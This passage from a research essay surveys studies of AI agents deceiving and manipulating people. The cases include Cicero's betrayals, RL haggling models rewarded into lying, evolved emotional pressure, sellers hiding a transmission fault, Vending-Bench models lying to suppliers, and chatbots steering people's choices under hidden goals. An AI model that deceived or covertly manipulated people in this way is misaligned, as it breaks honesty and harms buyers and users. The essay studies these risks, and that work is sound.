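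Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy player, is more disputed. Its developers tried to make it honest by training it to write messages that matched the moves it was planning, so a broken promise could just mean that its plan had changed. Peter Park and colleagues argue in *AI Deception* (2023) that changed plans don't explain everything Cicero did. In one game, it agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea, then promised England that it would protect the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

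It is less clear that deception made Cicero a strong player. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compared Cicero's messages with its moves and concluded that it won mainly through good strategy and was weak at deception and persuasion. Both papers could be right, since an agent can lie without being good at it.

### Why a reward for the outcome favours deception

Suppose an AI agent is selling the bicycle for its owner, and its reward is the price minus her $40 limit. If it bargains honestly, it gets $55, for a reward of 15. It could instead claim that someone else has offered $65. Suppose buyers who believe this pay $65 and the rest leave. If a buyer believes the claim with probability q, lying earns an average reward of 25q, so it earns more than honest bargaining when q is above 0.6.

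At q = 0.8, lying earns $20 on average, $5 more than honesty. A penalty removes this advantage only if it costs the agent more than $5 per lie on average. If buyers discover one lie in ten, the penalty has to be more than $50, nearly the price of the bicycle.

An agent can learn to lie without doing this calculation. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model to make whatever it did before a high reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the price, a false claim that raises the price is reinforced as much as a true one.

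*Used Car Salesbots?* tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to haggle over groceries. The reward was the model's own share of the possible gain, with nothing added for deception. Another AI model, which knew both sides' limits, rated the trained model's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). Training the model as a seller raised prices by 35% to 47% of the possible gain and lowered its honesty by up to 0.72 points. Training it as a buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the possible gain and lowered its honesty by 0.35 points. One trained seller got an average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to walk away.

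Lying produced only some of these gains. When the researchers removed the written messages and left only the offers, the trained buyer's advantage almost vanished. The trained seller still got higher prices, but its share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. The seller had apparently learned to make extreme offers as well as misleading claims.

### Evolving emotional pressure

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) left the model unchanged and evolved the emotions that AI buyers expressed. Each buyer had a table of probabilities for moving between seven states: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Before each message, the software used the table to pick an emotion and added a line such as "You feel angry" to the prompt. The researchers started with 20 random sets of emotional sequences, tested them in negotiations, and kept the most successful.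 They combined and randomly altered others to make new ones, and repeated the process for five generations.

They scored each completed deal with this formula:

R = α × b ÷ (1 + log e)

Here b is the discount as a share of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost, e is the number of turns, and α is a fixed weight. A buyer who failed to reach a deal scored zero. If the bicycle seller asks $60, has a cost of $40 and accepts $50, b is 0.5. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the buyer scores about 0.21 for a deal in four turns and 0.16 for one in eight. For the same price and number of turns, the score is the same whether or not the buyer lied about losing his job.

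The researchers tested the method on 20 sales and rentals, with three models as buyers and sellers. Evolved buyers got the largest discounts in all nine pairings and almost always reached a deal. In a separate test, the average discount rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five. Buyers who stayed angry or disgusted often beat buyers with no emotional instructions, but negative emotions made negotiations more likely to break down.

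In one transcript, an AI buyer had a target price of $2,700 for a used car. It wept, mentioned medical bills, and said $2,000 was "literally all I have left", then bought the car for $2,500.

Long and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a price reward can select for emotional pressure, but *Used Car Salesbots?* is better evidence that such a reward encourages deception. Long and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the payoff led sellers to use false urgency and false claims about the goods. But they evolved only the buyers, so evolution cannot explain what the sellers did. They also prompted the buyers to use emotional tactics, and did not count deceptive messages before and after evolution.

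### How often current models deceive

Most people will use models that nobody has trained specifically to haggle. In Shah and colleagues' simulated house sale, described earlier, o4-mini invented an outside offer or other alternative 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5%, and people 3%. Models did this more often when the researchers withheld details about the house and the local market. A model with no real sales to cite may be more likely to make up a reason for its price.

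Stronger models can lie far more often. *PieArena* counted false claims about facts, rules or the speaker's own limits and alternatives. Gemini 3 Pro made about 40 such claims per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 made 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 32 and Grok 4 made 11. Many models lied more when negotiating only over price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 in negotiations over several issues to 50 in those over price alone, perhaps because arguments about price depend more on claims the other side can't check.

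Models that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a slightly larger share of the gains. A typical difference in lying (one standard deviation) went with a share about 1.9 percentage points larger. This is only a correlation, and the lie counts are approximate. Eight AI judges agreed only modestly on what was a lie, although the one chosen for the final counts matched human annotators fairly well.

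Models also mislead when it doesn't help them. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, one side knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. In all five untrained models that the researchers tested, the informed side was usually misleading without lying outright. Yet informed sellers got only 28% to 42% of the gains. The uninformed buyers opened with more extreme offers, and the sellers gave ground. Their deception looks more like an imitation of how people haggle than a calculated strategy.

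Withholding facts about the goods can do more harm. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), AI sellers negotiated over a vehicle they knew had a transmission fault. Every seller model failed to disclose the fault when it threatened the sale. A monitoring system flagged between 83 and 179 deceptive events per 100 negotiations, depending on the models. Larger models were not consistently more deceptive.

### The same models in six situations

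A model that lies about prices won't necessarily lie about other things. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments. They varied the incentive, how much the model needed manipulation to succeed, and the instructions, which ranged from requiring honesty to permitting manipulation.

| Environment | What researchers measured | What affected it most |
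|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over tokens | Overstating one's valuation by more than 10% | Penalty for lying |
| Debate, arguing the false side | Change in jurors' beliefs | What jurors believed beforehand |
| Village sharing a common fund | Tokens kept back from the fund | Instructions |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers about a product | How faulty the product was |
| Committee choosing a candidate | Inflated ratings for a favourite | How weak the favourite was |
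| Sorting a user's email | Hiding messages on an unwelcome topic | Instructions |

Models that manipulated more in one environment did not reliably do so in another. The average correlation between rankings in the first five environments was only 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in sales. Six models are too few to measure each correlation precisely, but the results give little support to the idea that some models are more manipulative than others across environments.

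In the bargaining environment, two copies of a model talked for three rounds, then each stated how much it valued the tokens. Each received a share of 100 tokens in proportion to its stated value. With true values of 1 and 80, the first agent would get about 1.2 tokens if both were honest, but 50 if it claimed a value of 80.

Llama 3.3 70B lied in 9.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 11.9%, less often than the other four models. Their lies were also smaller. Only 1% of Llama's lies and 6% of Claude's overstated the value by more than 200 points, compared with 76% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 79% for Grok 4, 97% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT and DeepSeek results may come from older models, because the paper lists the technical names of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

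### Lying to suppliers

Longer simulations give models more chances to deceive. In Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business and bargains with suppliers. Radio Royal reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance over a year. According to Claude World, it got a 40% discount by telling one supplier that it bought only from them, although it had also ordered from competitors. It also invented rival price quotes. Sherry's *An AI Ran a Simulated Vending Machine Business* connects the test with Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its abilities and risks.

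The conduct of later Claude models did not steadily improve. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed only one of the deceptive and power-seeking practices seen in earlier models, price-fixing, and did it less often. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 again lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 made a record profit of $11,182 after lying to suppliers about better offers and breaking 11 agreements with rival businesses, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price, then immediately undercut them.

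These results show what the models can do when profit is the goal. As TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes, they don't prove that Opus 5 would behave the same way in a real business.

### Instructions, goals, errors and role-play

A false statement by an AI agent can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

**Instructed deception.** In some of Zaman and colleagues' scenarios, the prompt described misrepresentation as "a legitimate negotiation tactic". A model that then lies is doing what the prompt allowed, and the person who wrote the prompt bears much of the responsibility.

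**Some deception follows from a goal.** Nobody asked the trained seller in *Used Car Salesbots?* to mislead buyers, but misleading them served its goal of higher profit. The vending machine tests are a similar case, although the phrase "whatever it takes" could also be read as permission to deceive.

Some apparent deception is just factual error. One AI seller in *EvoEmo* turned down $600 for a road bike, then made a "final" offer of $500. This was plainly a mistake, since it hurt the seller. *PieArena* does not count bad arithmetic as lying, which matters because GPT-4.1 got only about 5% of its calculations right.

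Some deception may come from **role-play**. Prompts often tell a model to be a shopper or a homeowner, and it may invent personal details to fit the role. The buyer who claimed to have medical bills may have been playing a poor person as much as seeking a discount. After its system went down, Cicero once explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the lies stop when the prompt no longer permits them, permission was probably the cause. If they become more common as the profit from lying rises, the agent's goal is part of the cause. False statements made by mistake should hurt the agent about as often as they help it. Role-play is harder to isolate, because a model playing a tough haggler may lie for the same reasons a real one would.

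### Is it just bluffing?

Much of what these studies call deception is ordinary bargaining. *Used Car Salesbots?* rates honesty about one's own limit, and *PieArena* counts a false limit as a lie, but hardly anyone in Jung's surveys condemned a buyer for bluffing about his limit. Players of the game Diplomacy expect to be betrayed. An agent that always revealed its limit would serve its owner badly.

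Some of the counts include statements that mislead nobody. In one of Zaman and colleagues' examples, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 valued the tokens at 1 and 80. The first openly said that its value was below 10. The second proposed that both state 80 so that they could split the tokens equally. The first agreed, and the scoring system recorded a lie.

The objection is weaker when the lie is about something other than the speaker's limit. A buyer who isn't told about a transmission fault can end up worse off than with no deal, and most Americans in Jung's surveys condemned sellers who invented a rival buyer. Researchers could settle part of this dispute by reporting false limits, invented offers and lies about the goods separately, because a single lie rate combines lies that most people excuse with lies they don't.

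### What reduces deception

Plain instructions can greatly reduce deception, but they don't always work. When Zaman and colleagues told models that honesty was required, manipulation rates fell below 5% in both bargaining and sales. Llama, however, still hid about a fifth of the important emails on the unwelcome topic after being told never to let the topic affect its sorting. An agent's owner may also prefer not to require honesty if lying brings in more money.

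Penalties can also reduce deception. When the penalty for lying exceeded the possible gain, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying in the token game, while Llama barely changed. The penalty was only a number in the prompt, but it was exact. Vaguer statements about how the researchers would judge performance had little effect in most of the other environments. Real penalties are harder to apply, because the researchers knew each agent's true value and a buyer usually doesn't. Monitoring can make detection more likely, and sellers in *Thinking Out Loud* got lower prices when a monitor was watching.

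Developers can also change what they reward. Long and colleagues recommend penalising unethical tactics during training, because they doubt that telling a model to be honest is enough when training strongly rewards profit. *Used Car Salesbots?* cites a 2022 system by Yin-Hsiang Liao and colleagues that combined a detector for false statements with a reward designed to discourage lying. Such training can discourage only the lies the detector finds, so it might also teach a model to mislead in ways the detector misses.

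## Do people bargain differently when the other side is an AI?

A bicycle buyer may answer the message "I could do $58" differently if he knows that an AI agent wrote it. The agent may also behave differently from a person, for instance by conceding more readily, and this can change the price even if the buyer doesn't know he is talking to software. Experiments that separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the agent's behavior suggest that people tend to trust a counterpart less, and offer it less, when they believe it is an AI. But they can learn to trust it if it treats them well.

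### The label without the AI

The best test of how the label "AI" affects bargaining is *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), which analysed the choices of 2,234 people in the United States who bargained online in groups of three. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but every player was human. Nobody knew which label the others saw on them, so players labelled "AI" had no reason to bargain differently from those labelled "Human".

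Each group of three had 12 points to divide. Players could not talk, and made proposals by choosing cells on a grid. Any two players could make a deal that left the third with nothing, or all three could agree. A deal became final after the players in it had held it for ten seconds. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Groups played ten rounds with the same members and labels. Each player received a bonus of up to £3.06, based on their result in one randomly selected round.

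In groups with both labels, players labelled human earned an average of 87.9 pence a round and players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence, about 18% less. The AI label made players a little less likely to be in the final deal (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%). It also got them worse terms when they were in it (87.3 pence, compared with 99.6). Multiplying the chance of being in a deal by the average payoff from one gives a gap of about 15 pence:

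0.882 × 99.6 − 0.835 × 87.3 ≈ 15.0

Godazgar and colleagues attribute 29% of this gap to exclusion and 71% to worse terms. The terms were already worse in the opening offers. Players labelled human who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI offered 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players who unknowingly carried the AI label also offered more to the "human", but the difference was smaller (3.23 points versus 2.58).

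The AI label mostly moved money from one player to another. The average payoffs imply that a group with one player labelled as an AI earned about £2.42 a round in total, the same as a group with none, although groups where every player had the label earned about £2.30. But players in this game had little to lose by distrusting each other, since they could waste money only by delaying or failing to agree.

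Nearly a third of the people who joined a group in the experiment dropped out or did not meet the inclusion criteria, and the researchers did not check whether the labels affected who left. About 9% of those who remained said they had doubted that the "AI" players were really AI, so the measured gap may be slightly too small.

### Distrust or indifference?

Godazgar and colleagues suggest that players may have expected an AI to bargain differently, or may have felt less obliged to treat it fairly, but their experiment cannot tell these explanations apart. Some evidence comes from an earlier study, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,905 people played five games. ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant, who still received the money. In the versions that disclosed ChatGPT's role,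 people chose separately what to do if a person decided and if ChatGPT did. They got no feedback between games, so they could not be reacting to how ChatGPT played.

| Decision | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the other player with some money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Pick the most popular of five planets, to match the other player | 69% | 60% |
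| Average offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Average amount returned to a player who trusted them, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |

The stag hunt shows the effect of distrust. If both players cooperate, each earns 8. A player who refuses earns 5 if the other cooperates and 4 if not, while someone who cooperates alone earns 1. Nobody can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, because refusing would earn them 5 instead of 8. Cooperating earns more on average when the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. People who cooperated with a person but not with ChatGPT were probably less confident that ChatGPT would cooperate.

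People seem to have returned less money because they cared less about being fair when ChatGPT had made the decision, even though a real person would bear the loss. Distrust cannot explain this, because they were deciding what to do if the other side had already trusted them, and the game ended with their choice, so they had nothing to fear. In a questionnaire, participants also said they found the AI less trustworthy and were less concerned about equality when it decided.

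Distrusting ChatGPT was a mistake in the stag hunt, where it always cooperated. Anyone who refused to cooperate got 5 instead of 8, and the person ChatGPT was playing for got 1 instead of 8. People had better reason to be wary in the trust game, because ChatGPT often returned little. This version of ChatGPT was from January 2023, and a current one might play differently.

People may also take advantage of an AI they expect to be kind. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) summarises earlier research as showing that people tend to cooperate less with an AI than with each other, and to exploit it more. Godazgar and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, *People do not feel guilty about exploiting machines*. In Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player who betrayed a cooperative partner earned 8 instead of 5, so greed could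 explain the drop in cooperation as well as fear.

It is unclear how much cooperation people expect from an AI. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, Schneier quotes an experiment that, according to its title, shows that people expect "rationality and cooperation" from language models, but Dvorak and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT as less cooperative than people. The opponent's label also doesn't affect how people play in every experiment. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that players generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike.

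### When a person benefits from the AI's earnings

Most commercial agents bargain on someone's behalf, and people might treat an agent better if they remember this. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that AI players acted independently, and told others that they acted for people who had delegated their decisions. The AI label cost players 16.0 pence a round in the first set of groups and 14.8 pence in the second. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was not precise enough to rule out a modest effect.

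Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) found in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that having a person benefit from the AI's earnings affects some bargaining decisions more than others. They had 78 people at the University of Osaka divide 100 points over ten rounds. Some bargained with each other, some with GPT-5.4, and some with GPT-5.4 knowing that its earnings could determine another participant's pay. One player made an offer, and the other could accept it or refuse and make a counteroffer, with at most three offers in all. Each refusal made the points worth less to both players.

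On average, people made lower opening offers to GPT-5.4 (38.2 points, or 38.3 when someone else might benefit) than to other people (41.7 points). When nobody else could benefit, only 9 of 130 opening offers to GPT-5.4 were even splits, compared with 27 of 130 between people. People accepted 86% of GPT-5.4's offers of less than half when nobody else could benefit and 98% when somebody could, compared with 85% of such offers from other people.

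People therefore seem less willing to punish an AI by refusing its offers when a person benefits from its earnings, but no more generous in their own offers. This would explain why Godazgar and colleagues found a similar penalty for independent and delegated AI players, and why Dvorak and colleagues' participants offered ChatGPT less even though it always played for someone. Ozkes and colleagues also found that people gave up more money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

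### Learning to prefer a trustworthy AI

In the group bargaining game, the penalty did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. But it can disappear when the AI gives people a good reason to change their minds. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by the same researchers, describes two experiments with 675 people in more detail.

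In each round, a "selector" received 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. Points given to a candidate tripled to 30, and the candidate returned as many as they had decided to. Before choosing, the selector could ask each candidate a question. Some candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the bots returned about 19 points on average, while human candidates in the same groups returned about 11.

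Selectors who did not know about the bots chose people and bots about equally often, although the bots' messages were more than twice as long and should have been easy to recognise. These selectors credited people with the bots' generosity and did not learn that one kind of candidate was more generous. By the last round, they expected human candidates to return 13.7 points, but those candidates returned 9.7.

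In the second experiment, some selectors saw labels showing which candidates were bots. They preferred people at first, choosing them for 59% of their investments in the first two rounds, but for only 42% in the last five. The labels also reduced the average loss due to poor choices from 3.9 points to 2.7.

These bots were much more generous than people, and after every round selectors saw what both candidates would have returned. In Godazgar and colleagues' game, the "AI" players were actually people, so they behaved like any other player. Players who made them low offers may still have got deals, and so had no reason to offer more. Learning would be even slower in a real sale, where a buyer might not discover a lie about a bicycle frame for months.

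### What caution protects, and what it costs

Lower trust and less guilt could help people resist pressure from an AI. A line like "I gave up my whole Saturday for this" should have little effect on a buyer who knows that software wrote it. Fu and colleagues' participants reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with the AI than with a person. However, GPT-5.4 almost always opened by offering 40 points, so its steady behaviour may have kept people calm as much as the AI label did. None of these experiments had an AI use guilt, flattery or false deadlines, so this protection is a reasonable but untested guess.

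The protection is probably incomplete. An agent could restore some of the guilt by mentioning its principal, for example by saying the bicycle's owner needs rent money. Feeling less angry also has a drawback, because anger can lead people to refuse a bad deal. In the last five rounds of Fu and colleagues' experiment, people were more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI than from other people. Some people may also trust an AI's figures too much. Fu and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Jin (2024) in which consumers moved less in their counteroffers to an algorithm because they thought its prices were better informed.

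Caution can also cost both sides money. In the bicycle sale with delivery, the buyer does better on average by opening up if the seller reciprocates more than 40% of the time. Suppose the seller's AI agent would reciprocate half the time, but the AI label makes the buyer think the chance is only 30%. He will keep quiet and get $15, when opening up would have earned him $16.25 on average. The seller loses more, since her average gain falls from $28.75 to $15. But if the agent would reciprocate only 20% of the time, the buyer's caution saves him $2.50 on average.

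In a study by Dvorak and colleagues, participants who could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as they did towards people, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. A separate group of 647 people usually couldn't tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, but did better than chance in four of the five games when they also saw written reasons for the decisions. An agent that hides what it is might therefore be able to use the trust people normally give each other.

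Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues report in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* that people may cooperate less with a machine when they know it is one. This gives even honest principals a reason not to disclose that they are using an AI. Dvorak and colleagues' participants delegated 41% of their decisions when they could do so secretly and 38% when the other player would know. Jiang and colleagues' results are more encouraging for disclosure, because people who could see the labels eventually made better choices. Disclosure helped there because the bots deserved more trust than people gave them, but with a deceptive agent it would help by letting people stay cautious.

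### Should people be ruthless with a bot?

A common piece of advice is to bargain ruthlessly with a bot, since it has no feelings to hurt. Fu and colleagues' data make it possible to test this. They asked GPT-5.4 to respond 100 times to every possible opening offer from 0 to 100 points. When it refused, it usually proposed that the person take 60 points. The delay would reduce these to 60 × 0.6 = 36. If the AI accepts an offer of x points with probability a, and the person accepts its usual counteroffer, the person's average result is:

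a(100 − x) + 36(1 − a)

| Points offered to the AI | Chance that it accepts | Person's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | About 50 |

Offering the AI 38 points earns a person over 11 points more than offering an even split. Offering only 24 does slightly worse than an even split because the AI usually refuses. Refusing leaves the AI worse off, since the 40 points it keeps in its counteroffer are worth only 16 after the delay. Ruthless bargaining would work against an AI that accepted anything better than its alternative, but this one often rejected low offers. People in the experiment offered an average of 38.2 points, close to the best offer they could make.

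Other models may concede more easily. The 2024 language models that Qian and colleagues tested in their chip-trading game accepted most offers. But a buyer usually can't tell which model he is facing or what limit its owner has set.

The evidence supports asking an AI for a better price without guilt and being prepared for it to refuse, but not making extreme offers or treating every issue as a fight. A buyer who takes "be ruthless" to mean "reveal nothing" may never mention that he needs the bicycle delivered. If the agent does give in to him, its principal bears the loss.

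## How far can a manipulative AI move people in conversation?

In the bargaining experiments so far, people who distrusted an AI were mostly reacting to a label or to offers made without any argument. An AI that argues its case at length may be harder to resist. Researchers have tested this by giving chatbots a goal, often a hidden one, and measuring changes in people's opinions, their choices and how they use money. Only the choices and the use of money resemble bargaining, because a buyer who comes to think $60 is a fair price loses nothing until he pays it. Short conversations with an AI have changed all three, sometimes by a lot, but the stakes were low and most of the effect on opinions faded within months.

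### Advice from an assistant with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people consult an AI assistant about hypothetical decisions. Some made financial decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others made emotional decisions about how to cope with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. The harmful emotional options were avoiding the problem, venting and self-blame.

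All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and received the results of the participant's personality test. The researchers instructed a neutral assistant to serve the participant's interests. They gave a manipulative assistant a hidden goal. It would earn 100 points if the participant came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 points for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third assistant had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and urgency. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an assistant for at least ten turns.

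| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant in financial decisions and 62.3% for the manipulative one, which would reduce the effect of the hidden goal from about 33 percentage points to about 27. In both sets of figures, more than a quarter of people using the neutral assistant switched to a harmful financial option, even though it didn't push them towards it.

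Adding a list of tactics to the manipulative assistant's prompt did not lead more people to harmful options. But the prompt already told the assistant to pursue a hidden goal and to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, and GPT-4o had presumably learned a good deal about persuasion in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a hidden goal alone would work as well, although Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough.

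The assistant with the list rarely used the harsher tactics. In financial conversations, only 3% of its replies created urgency and 2% used guilt, while about 30% tried to make the person feel good and 23% diverted attention.

The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, and few participants mentioned signs of them in their comments. In financial decisions, 13% did so after talking to the manipulative assistant, 29% after talking to the one that also had a list of tactics, and nobody after talking to the neutral one. In emotional decisions, the figures were 8%, 10% and 2.5% respectively. At least three-quarters of people in every group called their assistant helpful. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective, although each group had only about 40 people.

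These results concern hypothetical choices. Participants worked from a request written for an imaginary user and budget, so a bad decision had no consequences for them.

### Choices with something at stake

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to real shopping. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search page, and others talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

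When the search page listed sponsored books first, 22% of people chose one. With a chatbot that also listed them first but described every book neutrally, a similar share did (27%). When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61% chose one, and 56% still did when they were warned and could see "Sponsored" labels. When they also told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer people chose one (41%), but only 15% reported any bias, compared with 22% when it promoted the books without trying to hide its intent.

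The chatbots did much of this by making the other books sound less appealing, either by adding caveats to their descriptions or by keeping them short and flat. Both predicted success better than praise did, but the effect of praise is hard to measure because the chatbots praised almost every sponsored book. Outright false claims were rare. A shop's chatbot could use the same methods on a buyer who asks it to compare two bicycles, without saying anything false.

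Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. The result also suggests that most people cared little about their choice, since over 60% took $1 over a book that typically cost about $7. And because the software picked the sponsored books at random, they were probably about as good as the others, which makes steering people toward them easier than steering people into a bad deal.

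People have a better reason to resist persuasion when a wrong choice costs them money. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz that rewarded people for correct answers to ten questions, each with two possible answers. Most quiz takers chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The persuader had to argue for the wrong answer on a random half of the questions. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker gave the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that the advice might not help.

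When persuaders argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 89% of the time with Claude and 85% with a human. When persuaders argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. Some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so the wrong-answer rates overstate how many people the persuaders misled. Claude's deceptive advice still made people less accurate than those who took the quiz alone. With about five deceptive questions per quiz, Claude's lead of about ten percentage points over the human persuaders comes to roughly half an extra wrong answer per person.

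Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable.

### Opinions about politics

The largest persuasion experiments measure only opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured the effect by comparing final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

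Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was most effective, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences sympathetically, was less effective than the basic instruction.

Training helped as well. In one method, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model predicted how far each would move the person. The software then sent the reply with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points.

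Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that the models made, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing supporting facts starts to run out of true ones.

Skilled people did worse than AI at the same task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several recent models with laypeople, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters outperformed the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

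The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it and studied its replies. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell who was misleading them, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied.

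A bicycle buyer couldn't check 37 claims about frames, tyres and resale prices in 15 minutes, but he doesn't have to believe any of them. He needs to check only the few that would change how much he would pay.

### Signatures and small sums

An AI that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged people to sign real petitions and support the organisations behind them. The conversations raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one study and by 20 in another. The effect on donations was smaller, an increase of about 8 pence per person.

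The models and prompts that changed opinions most did not gather the most signatures. Across 15 combinations in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. These results make opinion experiments a poor guide to purchases, though there were too few strategies to establish that the two effects are unrelated.

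The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, which may be closer to what happens in a sale. A buyer who has come to look at a bicycle probably wants one already, so the seller's AI only has to get him to pay that day, not change his mind about cycling.

The researchers who tested the debaters also ran a fundraising contest. Eighteen canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed against Claude Opus 4.6. After a conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence. This is good evidence that an AI can persuade people to give money, but the study only tested donations of up to £1 from money people had just received.

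The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues measured both people's preferences and their decisions about money. The 10,101 participants, from the United Kingdom, the United States and India, either talked with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that argued for one side. In the financial part, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. Of the people who initially favoured the fund that the AI or the cards argued against, 65% switched after talking to an AI instructed to use manipulative tactics, 62% after talking to an AI given only a hidden goal, and 35% after reading the cards.

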